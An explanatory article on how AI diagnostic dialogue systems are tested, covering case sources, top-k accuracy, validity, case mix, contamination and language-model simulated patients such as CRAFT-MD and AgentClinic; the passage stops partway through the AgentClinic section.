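# Testing medical diagnosis systems on simulated and real patient cases

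## What a diagnostic test of an AI system consists of

A diagnostic dialogue system is software that questions a patient in conversation and proposes diagnoses. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to produce text. Researchers measure such a system's accuracy by giving it cases and counting how often it finds the right diagnosis. The result depends on the cases as well as the system. Patients invented by a doctor for the test are much easier to obtain than real patients, and may also be easier to diagnose.

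An invented consultation will show what there is to count. A woman of 41 types that she has had a bad stomach ache since yesterday. The system asks where it hurts, and she answers that it is high up on the right, under the ribs. The pain began an hour after dinner; at first it came and went, and now it stays. She has had it twice before, never for this long. Asked about fever, she replies that she felt hot in the night but owns no thermometer. After some questions about medicines, alcohol and pregnancy, the system offers a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of diagnoses that could explain the complaint:

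1. gallstone pain without inflammation
2. an inflamed gallbladder
3. a stomach ulcer
4. an inflamed pancreas
5. acid reflux

The next day an ultrasound scan shows an inflamed gallbladder. Whether the system was right depends on how one counts.

### The five parts of a test

Any diagnostic test of an AI system has five parts: the case, whoever answers for the patient, the information released, the reference diagnosis and the scoring rule.

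The case here is the woman herself. A doctor could also write her up as a test case, describing a 41-year-old woman with a day of constant pain under the right ribs, a temperature of 38.6 °C, and sharp pain when she breathes in while the examiner presses there. The written case involves the same disease but is much easier to diagnose, because the doctor knew the answer and chose findings that lead to it.

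Someone or something then has to answer the questions: the patient, an actor, a language model, or a researcher who reads a case description and types in replies. Even the choice of researcher affects the score. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, point out that studies on written cases have only a few testers, so differences between them can distort the measured accuracy.

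A system's diagnostic accuracy depends on how much information it is given about the case. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) split 377 published hospital cases into successive events, about eight per case, and gave them to language models step by step. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 model listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 27% of cases. Its accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first event and the fifth. When the researchers removed the important normal findings, which a doctor learns only by asking or looking for them, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in first place fell by about 2–3%. A dialogue system has to ask for these findings, whereas a system that reads a finished case is given them all.

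Researchers score the system against a reference diagnosis, which they treat as correct. For the woman with the stomach ache, this diagnosis is based on a scan. For a written case, it is the diagnosis the author gives, and for a patient who recovers at home without tests, it is a doctor's best judgement.

Finally, the scoring rule defines what counts as a match and how far down the system's list a match can be. Suppose the correct diagnosis is an inflamed gallbladder, and the system lists gallstone pain first and an inflamed gallbladder second. A strict scorer would record a match in second place, while a lenient one might accept gallstone pain as close enough, since gallstones usually cause both, and record a match in first place.

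### Where the cases come from

The case source is where a test case comes from, which can be a publication, a medical record, a living patient, or someone who wrote the case for a test. In practice, researchers choose the source and the way of presenting the case together, and six combinations cover most of the literature.

| Case source | What the system faces | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
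| Vignette | A short written description of a patient, usually with one agreed diagnosis | Very low; anyone can reuse it | Complete: the author fixes every finding | Low: brief, tidy, composed with the answer in mind |
| Published case | A real patient's case, written up by doctors for a journal | Low, apart from licences | High, within what the journal printed | Mixed: a real illness, usually a rare or puzzling one |
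| Simulated patient | A language model told to answer as the patient in a case description | Low, even for thousands of conversations | High over the facts, lower over the wording | A real exchange of questions and answers with an artificial patient |
| Patient actor | A person trained to play a patient from a script | High: hiring, training, scheduling | Fairly high; actors improvise a little | Human speech, scripted illness |
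| Record replay | Findings from a real patient's record, released when the system asks for them | Moderate: access, privacy, preparation | Moderate: nobody can supply what the record lacks | Real illness and findings, nobody to talk to |
| Clinic patient | A person who has come for care | Highest: consent, supervision, follow-up | Lowest | Full |

The rows overlap somewhat, because a simulated patient and an actor both work from a case description, which may be a vignette or may come from a record. A test can therefore combine a lifelike conversation with a case as tidy as a textbook's, or an artificial conversation with a messy case.

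Researchers have practical reasons to test with case vignettes rather than real patients. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* lists ethical concerns about involving patients and the difficulty of comparing one patient with another. However, according to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, expert-written vignettes can be medically sound yet too few to reflect the variety of people who seek care. Randomly sampling real cases captures more of that variety, but it yields many similar common complaints and may miss a rare, dangerous one.

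Hiring actors to play patients poses logistical and financial problems, and actors cannot cover the full social diversity of patients, according to *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025). Medical schools have the same problem, and *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lutfi, 2026) describes patients simulated by a language model as the cheaper alternative that scales. Testing with clinic patients is even more expensive. A study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic dialogue system, ran from April to November 2025 to collect 100 conversations, each supervised live by a physician (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*).

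### Top-k accuracy

Most of the figures in this field are top-k accuracies. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases whose reference diagnosis is among the first k entries of the list. If r is the position of the reference diagnosis on the list for a given case, and N is the number of cases, then

top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) / N

A case never counts as a hit if its reference diagnosis is missing from the list. Suppose a test has four cases. The reference diagnosis is second on the list for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, first for another patient, sixth for a third and absent for the fourth. Top-1 accuracy is then 25%, top-3 accuracy 50% and top-10 accuracy 75%. Accuracy can only stay the same or rise as k grows, so "75% accurate" means little without the value of k. Some papers write top-1, top-10 and top-20 accuracy as M1, M10 and M20.

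The right k depends on who reads the list. A correct diagnosis in eighth place may be a useful reminder to a doctor, but it is little help to a patient deciding whether to go to hospital tonight. Top-k accuracy also counts all misses equally, so missing an inflamed pancreas lowers the score by the same amount as missing acid reflux.

### Whether the score means what people take it to mean

A test is valid if its score means what people take it to mean. Psychologists developed this idea for tests of intelligence and depression, which nobody can measure directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medical tests of language models. The form that matters most for diagnosis is predictive validity, which is how well test scores predict performance with real patients.

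Alaa and colleagues matched each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination, with ten notes from a hospital's records in which the doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven language models on both the exam questions and the real cases. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases correctly. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored 54% on the exam and 48% on the real cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published figures, is close to zero.

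They also calculated how often a model was right on a real case when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. This figure would approach 100% if the exam were perfectly predictive. For GPT-4 it was 29%, one point above its accuracy on all the real cases, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the real case. For the other six models, the gain was a modest 3 to 14 points.

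The experiment is a proof of concept and has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Cases counted as similar if they shared a drug or diagnosis, which is a loose criterion. Some of the drop may be due to the change in format, since the exam offered answer choices and the notes did not. The models are also several generations old. The method is still useful, but few test makers have adopted it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks from all fields, found widespread gaps in validity.

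### From hospital conferences to clinic patients

The oldest case source for diagnostic software is the clinicopathological conference. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston holds these conferences, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published them since 1923. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes how an expert physician hears a patient's history and preliminary test results, reasons through a differential diagnosis and commits to an answer, and how the published case ends with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Each published case therefore gives testers a reference diagnosis and a physician's answer to compare with the software's.

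In an early test, Miller, Pople and Myers ran INTERNIST-I, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, on 19 of the conferences. Their paper, *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported that it did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the expert discussants. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared four programs on 105 difficult cases of actual patients, written up by ten experts. No program did best on every measure.

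Language models were later tested on the same conference cases. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, and their scores are of historical interest, as in a way is the test itself. The patients were real, but Buckley and colleagues call the cases "highly curated and information dense". They were chosen to teach, so the case of the woman with the inflamed gallbladder would probably not have been published in the journal.

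Vignettes became prominent with symptom checkers, the websites and apps that ask laypeople about their symptoms and return possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, such as a clot in the lung; a third described problems for an ordinary appointment, such as a middle ear infection; and a third described complaints that need no doctor, such as colds. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of 770 evaluations and within the first 20 in 58%.

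These scores are from 2015 and measure software that predates today's language models, so they don't represent the current state of the art. They are also less precise than the confidence interval suggests. The 95% interval around the 34% runs from 31% to 37%, about what 770 independent trials would give, but the 770 evaluations reuse the same 45 vignettes. A different set of 45 could have changed the result by more than three percentage points.

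Even so, researchers kept using the vignettes. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that physicians who worked through them put the right diagnosis first 72% of the time, and that apps did so 45.5% of the time when the test was repeated with 2020 versions. Better software may not explain all of the apps' improvement, because the repeat also changed which apps were tested and what information they received. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), who ran the repeat and described it in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, left out apps with few downloads or poor reviews. Two physicians on the team also added details that the apps were likely to ask for, such as when the complaint began, before an assistant typed the cases in.

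Two systematic reviews collected the studies of that period. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) covered 27 studies. It found that diagnostic accuracy varied between systems and was generally low, and that evidence on safety was weak. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) included ten studies, of which five used vignettes, three used patients in clinics or emergency departments, and two used emergency department records. Among the studies that reported average top-1 accuracy, it ranged from 19% to 37.9%.

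Both the lowest and highest figures in that range come from real patients, with the vignette studies in between. The lowest, 19%, comes from 34 people with inflammatory arthritis, and the highest, 37.9%, from 214 people with low-priority complaints in an emergency department. The kind of illness evidently mattered a great deal. One checker, WebMD, was tested in eight of the ten studies, and its top-1 accuracy ranged from 3% on the records of emergency patients with hepatitis C to 53% on a set of Australian vignettes.

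When chatbots built on language models spread after 2022, researchers mostly began again with written questions. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% used public benchmarks made from medical exams, while 40% used hospital data. An exam question has no patient to question, so it cannot test the part of diagnosis that consists of gathering information. Researchers used simulated patients and actors to test that part, and later turned to patient records and clinics. By the time the study of o1-preview was published in *Science* in April 2026, it had added the records of 76 emergency patients to its prepared cases, as Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports. AMIE was tested first with actors and then in the Boston clinic.

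Researchers still use the older case sources alongside the newer ones. In April 2026, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* compared 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the teaching pages of a medical manual.

### How many studies use real patient data

The best-known count, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, covers 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% tested a model on data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and vignettes. The figure is approximate because reviewers working with GPT-4 assigned the categories from titles and abstracts and opened the methods sections only when they disagreed. They could have missed hospital records that a study mentioned only in its methods.

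Later reviews report higher shares. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review from October 2025, found that 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) used real patient data. Another 48 described their methods too vaguely for the reviewers to tell, so the true share could be from 24% to 50%. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, from February 2026, found that 32% of 31 studies used real patient data, most of them retrospective.

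There may well be a rise from 5% to 24% to 32%, but these figures cannot establish it because they cover different specialties, and an eye clinic with stored images can obtain real data more easily than most. "Real patient data" is also a wide category that includes scans and paragraphs from records as well as people in a clinic. For dialogue systems, the evidence was thinner than any of these percentages suggest. Bedi and colleagues found conversation among the tasks in only 3.3% of their 519 studies, or about 17, and some of those conversations may not have involved patients.

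## Why the same system can score differently on different cases

The same diagnostic dialogue system can score 89% on one set of cases and 66.5% on another. One cause is case mix, the proportions of common, rare, typical and unclear cases in a test set. Another is how much of the relevant information reaches the system.

### Case mix

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each type of case, weighted by how common each type is:

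accuracy = sum over case types of (share of cases × accuracy on that type)

A hypothetical system correctly diagnoses 95% of typical cases, 65% of atypical cases and 40% of unclear cases, and is run on three hypothetical test sets.

| Invented test set | Typical | Atypical | Unclear | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | 80% | 20% | 0% | 89% |
| Clinic patients | 30% | 40% | 30% | 66.5% |
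| Hard published cases | 0% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

For the vignettes the sum is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. For the clinic it is 0.3 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 66.5%. A system's accuracy on prepared cases can be higher or lower than its accuracy in the clinic. A developer who tested only on the vignettes would overestimate the system's accuracy in the clinic by 22.5 percentage points, and one who tested only on the hard published cases would underestimate it by 16.5.

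Differences of this size between easy and hard cases are realistic, at least for people. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns averaged 65% on easy cases and 40% on hard ones.

Case mix alone can change a system's score considerably. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) compared software's performance on two sets of 45 cases. The task was triage (judging how urgently someone needs care), not diagnosis. One set was the textbook-style vignettes that Semigran and colleagues wrote in 2015. The other was posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and ask doctors for advice, chosen so that the complaints matched those people usually type into symptom checkers. Five language models averaged 57.8% on the vignettes and 67.6%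 on the posts, while symptom checkers scored 48.9% and 67.8%.

The old set has 15 cases at each of three levels of urgency. The published averages imply that the new set has 2 emergencies, 30 problems for an ordinary appointment and 13 complaints that need no doctor. In the old set, language models correctly recognised 88% of the problems for an ordinary appointment. Applying their old accuracies at each level to the new proportions gives an overall accuracy of 67.0%, so the change in case mix accounts for almost the whole gain.

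For the symptom checkers, the same calculation gives only 52.0%, so most of their gain must have another cause. The wording of the posts may have helped. The comparison was also less even, because the older results date from 2020 and in the new test a checker counted as right if either of two testers got the correct advice from it.

Some test sets have a mix of cases that no clinic would see. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,407 published case reports, aiming for 20 from each of 72 disease groups. This covers medicine well, but an uncommon group counts as much as a common one.

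### Spectrum effects

Doctors have long had this problem with blood tests and scans. They describe such a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that studies can misrepresent a test's performance if they include too narrow a range of people, even though both measures look like fixed properties of the test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why.

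Many diseases lie on a continuum, and every test has some error. A small error can turn a positive diabetes result into a negative one if a person's blood sugar is just above the cut-off, but not if it is far above. The test therefore makes more mistakes in a group with many people near the cut-off. Disease severity and other illnesses also affect how often a test is wrong, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*.

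Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. A family doctor then uses the test on patients with coughs and sore throats, 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected based on the first study's figures, but a 50% chance based on the second's.

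A dialogue system has no single cut-off, but something similar happens when two diagnoses fit a patient almost equally well. Test makers tend to leave such patients out. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, report that most studies criticise the usual vignettes as artificial, idealised and unambiguous. Simulated patients can have the same fault. Every patient in *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, fully meets the diagnostic criteria for the target disorder, so the test excludes people who fall one symptom short of a diagnosis, even though psychiatrists see them regularly.

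*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that results from a narrow patient sample are still correct for that kind of patient. A score on clear-cut patients is therefore correct for them, but it is a mistake to apply it to everyone else.

### What the patient reveals

Accuracy also depends on what the system learns about each patient. Suppose the diagnosis turns on one key finding, such as the fever of the woman with the inflamed gallbladder. Writing P for probability,

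P(correct) = P(finding obtained) × P(correct if obtained) + P(finding not obtained) × P(correct if not obtained)

In another invented example, a system is right 90% of the time when the patient reveals the finding and 30% of the time otherwise. If a simulated patient reveals it in 95% of conversations, the system's accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. If real patients reveal it in 60% of conversations, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

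This 21-point drop is close to the 22.5 points in the case mix example, so nobody could tell from the overall scores which was which. To separate them, researchers have to report accuracy for each type of case and count how often the system obtained the key findings.

A system can miss a finding because it never asks about it, or because the patient cannot answer. The woman with the stomach ache, for example, had no thermometer, so she could not give her temperature. Patients may also not realise that a detail matters. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports this problem among people who used chatbots. If a system asks the right question in 80% of conversations and gets a useful answer in 75% of those, it obtains the finding in 60% of all conversations.

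When a diagnosis needs several findings, the system is more likely to miss at least one. If a patient reveals each of three findings 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system gets all three in 86% of conversations. At 60% each, it gets all three in only 22%.

The formula assumes that the 90% and 30% stay the same for talkative and quiet patients, but quiet patients may also have illnesses that are harder to recognise.

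A replayed record can contain information that someone wrote down only because they already suspected the diagnosis. This hindsight leakage can give away too much, whereas a patient may reveal too little.

The 2024 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 emergency cases at three points in their care, so only the amount of information changed. The model found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases at triage, 69.6% after a doctor had seen the patient, and 79.7% at admission. The closely related o1-preview scored higher, at 88.6%, on cases from published hospital conferences. Those cases are difficult, which can lower a score, but they come with far more information than a triage nurse has, which can raise it.

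### Cases a model has seen before

A language model may have read a test case, with its answer, during training, which researchers call contamination. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that are together enough to justify treating a test score as an estimate of performance on new cases: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent samples from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition.

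Public tests are hard to keep out of training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new ones into repositories, forums and other datasets. The 2015 symptom checker vignettes have been public for more than a decade.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer choices of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. Across twelve models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on the questions that a model could reconstruct than on the others, and 14.5 points higher when the models had to answer without seeing the choices.

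If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, scoring 7.4 points higher on those questions raises its overall score by about 2 points. Without answer choices, the increase is just under 4 points. These estimates could be too high, because easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or too low, because a model may have seen questions it cannot reconstruct. Still, the effect looks small compared with that of withholding the answer choices, which cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

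Researchers can also compare a model's scores on cases published before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points less on newer ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on newer cases, but the largest drop was 3.99%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of contamination, because newer cases may also require newer medical knowledge.

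o1-preview scored 79.8% on hospital conference cases from before the cut-off and 73.5% on those from after it. The difference was not statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, only 34 cases came after the cut-off, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

The safest way to rule out memorization is to keep the test cases private. The study of o1-preview also used six cases that had never been made public, so memorization cannot explain the model's median score of 97% on them.

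### Bias, ranking and failures

How much a distorted score matters depends on the test's purpose. If people want to know a system's accuracy, the score should be unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low. They may instead want to know which of several systems is best, or which mistakes a system will make in use. A test can serve one of these purposes well and the others badly.

If a simulation overstated every system's accuracy by 20 points, one good study in a clinic would reveal this, and people could subtract 20 points from later scores. A hospital that bought the system with the highest score would still get the best one, and a developer who kept the higher-scoring version after each change would still make progress. The bias would mislead only someone who took the score at face value, for example to decide whether a system was safe enough to release.

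If a simulation ranks systems in the wrong order, subtracting the same amount from every score won't correct the ranking. A hospital that relies on it buys a worse system, and a developer keeps the wrong changes. The information formula shows how this can happen. Suppose system A is right 95% of the time with the key finding and 20% without it, while system B is right 90% and 50% of the time. If patients reveal the finding in 95% of conversations, A is right 91% of the time and B 88%. If they reveal it in 60%, A is right 65% of the time and B 74%. B is more accurate when patients reveal the finding in fewer than about 86% of conversations.

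Evidence from other fields suggests that systems often keep their ranking even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers recreated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but stayed in the same order. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) likewise found that changing the mix of test items affected language models' rankings less than their scores.

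The ranking of medical systems can change with the test cases. When Kopka and colleagues moved from the old vignettes to the forum posts, Drugs.com fell from first among the symptom checkers to joint seventh, and Healthwise rose from fifth to joint first. The order of the five language models also changed, but their scores were so close that chance could explain it. When Alaa and colleagues compared exam questions with hospital notes, GPT-4's score fell by 43 points and Llama 3's by only 6, so the bias was far from constant.

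A simulation can rank systems well without being lifelike. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates people who use a conversational search engine. Its ranking of search systems agreed closely with that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a Kendall's tau of up to 0.91 (1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). But its simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The rankings agreed because of how the simulator judged search results, and those judgments did not depend on its messages. In a diagnostic conversation, the patient's messages are the evidence for the diagnosis, so unrealistic messages could distort the results more.

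Simulated users are often unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks. On a 100-point index of likeness to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Unrealistic simulators can also hide failures that affect only some users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests with simulated users obscured differences between demographic groups.

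A test meant to find failures needs different cases from a test meant to rank systems. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, all twelve models answered 1,448 of the 3,076 questions correctly, and all twelve got 107 wrong. Together these questions make up about half the test, but they don't affect how the models rank. Kopka and Feufel allow test makers to drop a case that no symptom checker solves, unless it is clinically plausible and doctors can solve it. Someone looking for dangerous mistakes would start with the cases that no system solves.

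*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used real cases that had been reported to regulators because someone had misjudged their urgency. The symptom checker was right in 91% of them. This is useful evidence about a known danger, but it doesn't estimate everyday accuracy, because the test included only past errors. Those errors also came from earlier triage, and new software may fail on quite different patients.

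### The case for simulation

The strongest reason to simulate patients is that some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Suppose a system makes a certain fatal mistake in one conversation in 1,000. The mistake has about a 10% chance of appearing in a clinic study with 100 patients. With 3,000 simulated conversations, the chance is 95%, provided that simulated patients provoke the mistake as often as real ones do. A tester can also spend a day simulating only heart attacks, and nobody dies if the system misses them.

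Simulation also lets researchers change one thing about a patient at a time. A simulated patient can have the same illness in two conversations and differ only in how much information he volunteers. In a clinic, patients who say little may also be older, sicker or more frightened than the others, so it is hard to know why a system does worse with them.

Simulated cases can be reused exactly, whereas a clinic can't supply the same patients twice. When Schmieding and colleagues ran the 45 vignettes from 2015 again in 2020, the median triage accuracy of symptom checkers was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% five years earlier. The kind of error had changed more than the number. In 2015 the checkers made 2.8 overcautious errors for every one that understated the urgency, and in 2020 only 1.1. The drawback of reusing cases is contamination, since a test that stays public long enough to compare one decade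 with the next will probably end up in training data.

Kopka and Feufel treat vignette tests as a preclinical stage, like laboratory work before a drug trial. Systems that do well go on to studies where people use them to make decisions, and then to clinical trials with real patients. Weak systems are eliminated early, when testing is cheap and no patient depends on the answer.

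## Tests in which a language model plays the patient

Researchers can test how well a system asks questions by giving the vignette only to a second language model, which plays the patient. This lets them turn a collection of exam questions into thousands of conversations within days.

### How a simulated consultation runs

Researchers paste a case, such as the doctor's write-up of the woman with the stomach ache, into the patient model's instructions and tell the model to answer questions in everyday language. The system under test has no access to the case. Researchers tell it to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it is confident of a diagnosis.

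The system asks what is wrong, and the patient model replies that her stomach has hurt since yesterday. When the system asks about fever, the patient model finds 38.6 °C in the case and says she has a fever. When the system asks whether her urine is dark, which the case doesn't mention, the patient model has to answer "I don't know" or make something up. After a few more questions, the system names a diagnosis.

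A third model, the grader, then checks whether the system's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis mean the same disease. If the reference diagnosis is an inflamed gallbladder, the grader should accept "acute cholecystitis", which is the medical name for it, and reject a stomach ulcer. When there are thousands of conversations, doctors usually check a sample instead of grading them all.

The real woman had no thermometer, but the language model playing her can give her temperature to a tenth of a degree because the doctor who wrote the case knew it. This kind of test can measure whether a system asks about fever, but not what a person with a fever would answer.

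### The cost of having to ask

The CRAFT-MD test measures this loss directly by giving the same models the same cases in several forms. Johri, Jeong and colleagues ran it on 2,000 cases in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). Of these, 1,800 came from MedQA, the licensing exam questions that Alaa and colleagues compared with hospital notes. The other 200 were about skin diseases, and half of those were new cases that the researchers kept private.

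The models tested were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Mistral-v2-7b from the French company Mistral, and LLaMA-2-7b from Meta. Each model diagnosed the cases from the full text and from a conversation, with and without four answer choices.

| Model | Full case, four choices | Conversation, four choices | Full case, no choices | Conversation, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
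| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell when it had to question the simulated patient instead of reading the full case, by 19.3 points with answer choices and 22.2 points without them. Removing the answer choices lowered its accuracy more, by 33.4 points on the full cases and 36.3 in conversation. LLaMA-2-7b's 31.9% in conversation is only a little better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices.

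Some of the drop without answer choices comes from the cases themselves. An exam question can fit several diseases, only one of which is among the choices. Johri and colleagues found skin cases like this in the public sets, and the models did better when the researchers kept only cases with a single possible diagnosis. Dermatologists who worked through the skin cases did about as well without choices (87%) as with them (86%).

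A model can do worse in conversation because it never obtains some findings or because it loses track of findings scattered over many messages. To separate these causes, the researchers condensed each conversation into a paragraph containing only what the patient model had revealed, then asked for a diagnosis again. Without answer choices, GPT-4 scored 27.2% on these summaries. This was 0.8 points higher than on the conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 21.4 points lower than on the full cases. Most of GPT-4's loss therefore seems to come from findings it never obtained, although the summaries may also have omitted a few.

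With answer choices, the summaries recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points GPT-4 had lost and 8.7 of the 21.1 points Mistral-v2-7b had lost, so losing track was a bigger problem for Mistral-v2-7b.

The models could not have obtained every missing finding by asking better questions. One of the cases describes blisters that break only under firm pressure, which a doctor finds by pressing on them. CRAFT-MD instructed the models to ask about symptoms, history and medicines, and a patient would not normally know the result of an examination. Some of the measured drop in accuracy when the models had to ask questions was therefore probably due to findings that no conversation would have produced.

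Asking questions helped GPT-4, the strongest model. Without answer choices, it diagnosed 13.3% of cases correctly from the patient's opening complaint alone, about half its accuracy after a full conversation. Follow-up questions barely changed LLaMA-2-7b's accuracy, which was 6.5% without them and 6.6% with them.

Dermatologists also read 180 of the conversations about skin diseases, 45 for each model. GPT-4 had gathered all the relevant history in 71% of its conversations, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for Mistral-v2-7b. In 53% of GPT-4's conversations, the patient had revealed enough for a dermatologist to identify a single most likely diagnosis, and in the rest GPT-4 had stopped asking questions too early.

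Comparing formats can also change how a developer judges an update. Between two versions of Mistral's model, accuracy on full cases without answer choices rose by 4.8 points, while accuracy in conversation fell by 1.5. A developer who tested only on written cases would have concluded that the model had improved, even though the new version was no better at diagnosing a patient it had to question.

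### How reliable the patient and the grader are

The system under test can lose points for the patient model's wrong answers, so Johri and colleagues had the dermatologists check the patient model too. It gave relevant and complete answers 94.25% of the time, and the incomplete ones typically came when the system asked several questions at once. It used medical jargon in 7.22% of conversations, whereas all the original vignettes contained some.

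They also report that the patient model answered accurately 99.995% of the time when the case contained the answer. That is one mistake in 20,000 answers, which would require more than 110 answers in each of the 180 conversations. The model was evidently very accurate, but the last digits of the figure mean little.

Questions that the case did not cover were a bigger problem. The patient model replied that it had no information, or denied having the symptom. A denial is risky because doctors treat the absence of a symptom as evidence. If the case of the woman with the gallbladder didn't mention vomiting and the patient model denied it, a good system would have reason to doubt the right diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that such answers may have lowered the models' scores.

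The grader agreed with the medical experts in 93.35% of its judgements. Errors at that rate are too rare to explain GPT-4's 22-point drop, but they matter more for the lowest scores, such as the 6.6% that two models got in conversation without answer choices. If the grader was wrong in 6.65% of cases, a system that never found the right diagnosis could have got the same score.

The method's main attraction is speed. According to the researchers, 10,000 conversations take 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 or 16 hours of expert checking. They estimate that people would need about 500 hours to play the patients and another 650 to evaluate the results. However, the 10,000 conversations reuse only 2,000 cases, so they are less informative than conversations about 10,000 different cases would be.

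### Test results, question limits and biases

CRAFT-MD has no way to carry out an examination or a blood test. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) adds a measurement model, which supplies test results when the system orders them. A moderator model does the grading. The format imitates the practical exams in which medical students question and examine actors.

AgentClinic has several case sets. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, from February 2026, used three of them:

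- 214 cases from MedQA
- 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital
- 120 picture puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with at least one X-ray, scan or photograph

The records needed the most preparation. A language model, Llama 4, rewrote them in the format of the practical exam, and people checked the results. The patient model then described a real person's findings in its own words. Records also have gaps and may reveal the diagnosis.

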